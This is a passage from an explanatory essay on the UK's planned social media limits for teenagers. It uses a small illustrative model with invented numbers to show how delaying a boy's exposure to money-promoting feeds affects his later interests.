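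Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, has presented the British policy as partly about how young people see the world, saying that children's "view on the world is shaped by powerful algorithms, likes and reactions". Most of the government's other reasons concern harmful content, dangerous strangers and time spent scrolling. Reducing that time could help teenagers even if feeds never change their values, because losing study time can limit their later choices, as the argument about an open future suggests.

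A limit of 16 also delays a teenager's first exposure until later in the formative window, when, going by the Swedish panel, an influence might be more likely to last. The earlier model of the boy's interest in money can be used to work out when a delay would help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his monthly openness to influence, k, is 0.1 until he turns 16, 0.04 from then until he turns 18, and 0.01 after that. His interest starts at 0.50. Money makes up 80% of what he sees while the feed is promoting it and 50% the rest of the time.

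| When the feed promotes money | His interest at 20 |
|---|---|
| From 14 to 15 | 0.52 |
| From 16 to 17 | 0.56 |
| From 14 to 18 | 0.73 |
| From 16 to 18 | 0.65 |

Moving a single year of these videos from 14 to 16 leaves him slightly more interested in money at 20, because his interest has less time to fall back while he is still open to change. But few teenagers who start using a feed at 14 give it up at 15. If he would otherwise have watched from 14 until 18, waiting until 16 reduces the lasting rise in his interest from 0.23 to 0.15. The delay helps here because it reduces his total exposure, and it would help less if he watched far more at 16 to make up for the delay.

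The feed he gets at 16 therefore matters a great deal. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the UK government plans to turn off autoplay and impose overnight curfews by default, though teenagers will be able to reverse both. It also plans to switch off livestreaming and contact with strangers. None of these measures changes how a feed chooses its videos, so a British boy could get his first fully personalised feed at 16, just as he is deciding what to study and whether to stay in education.
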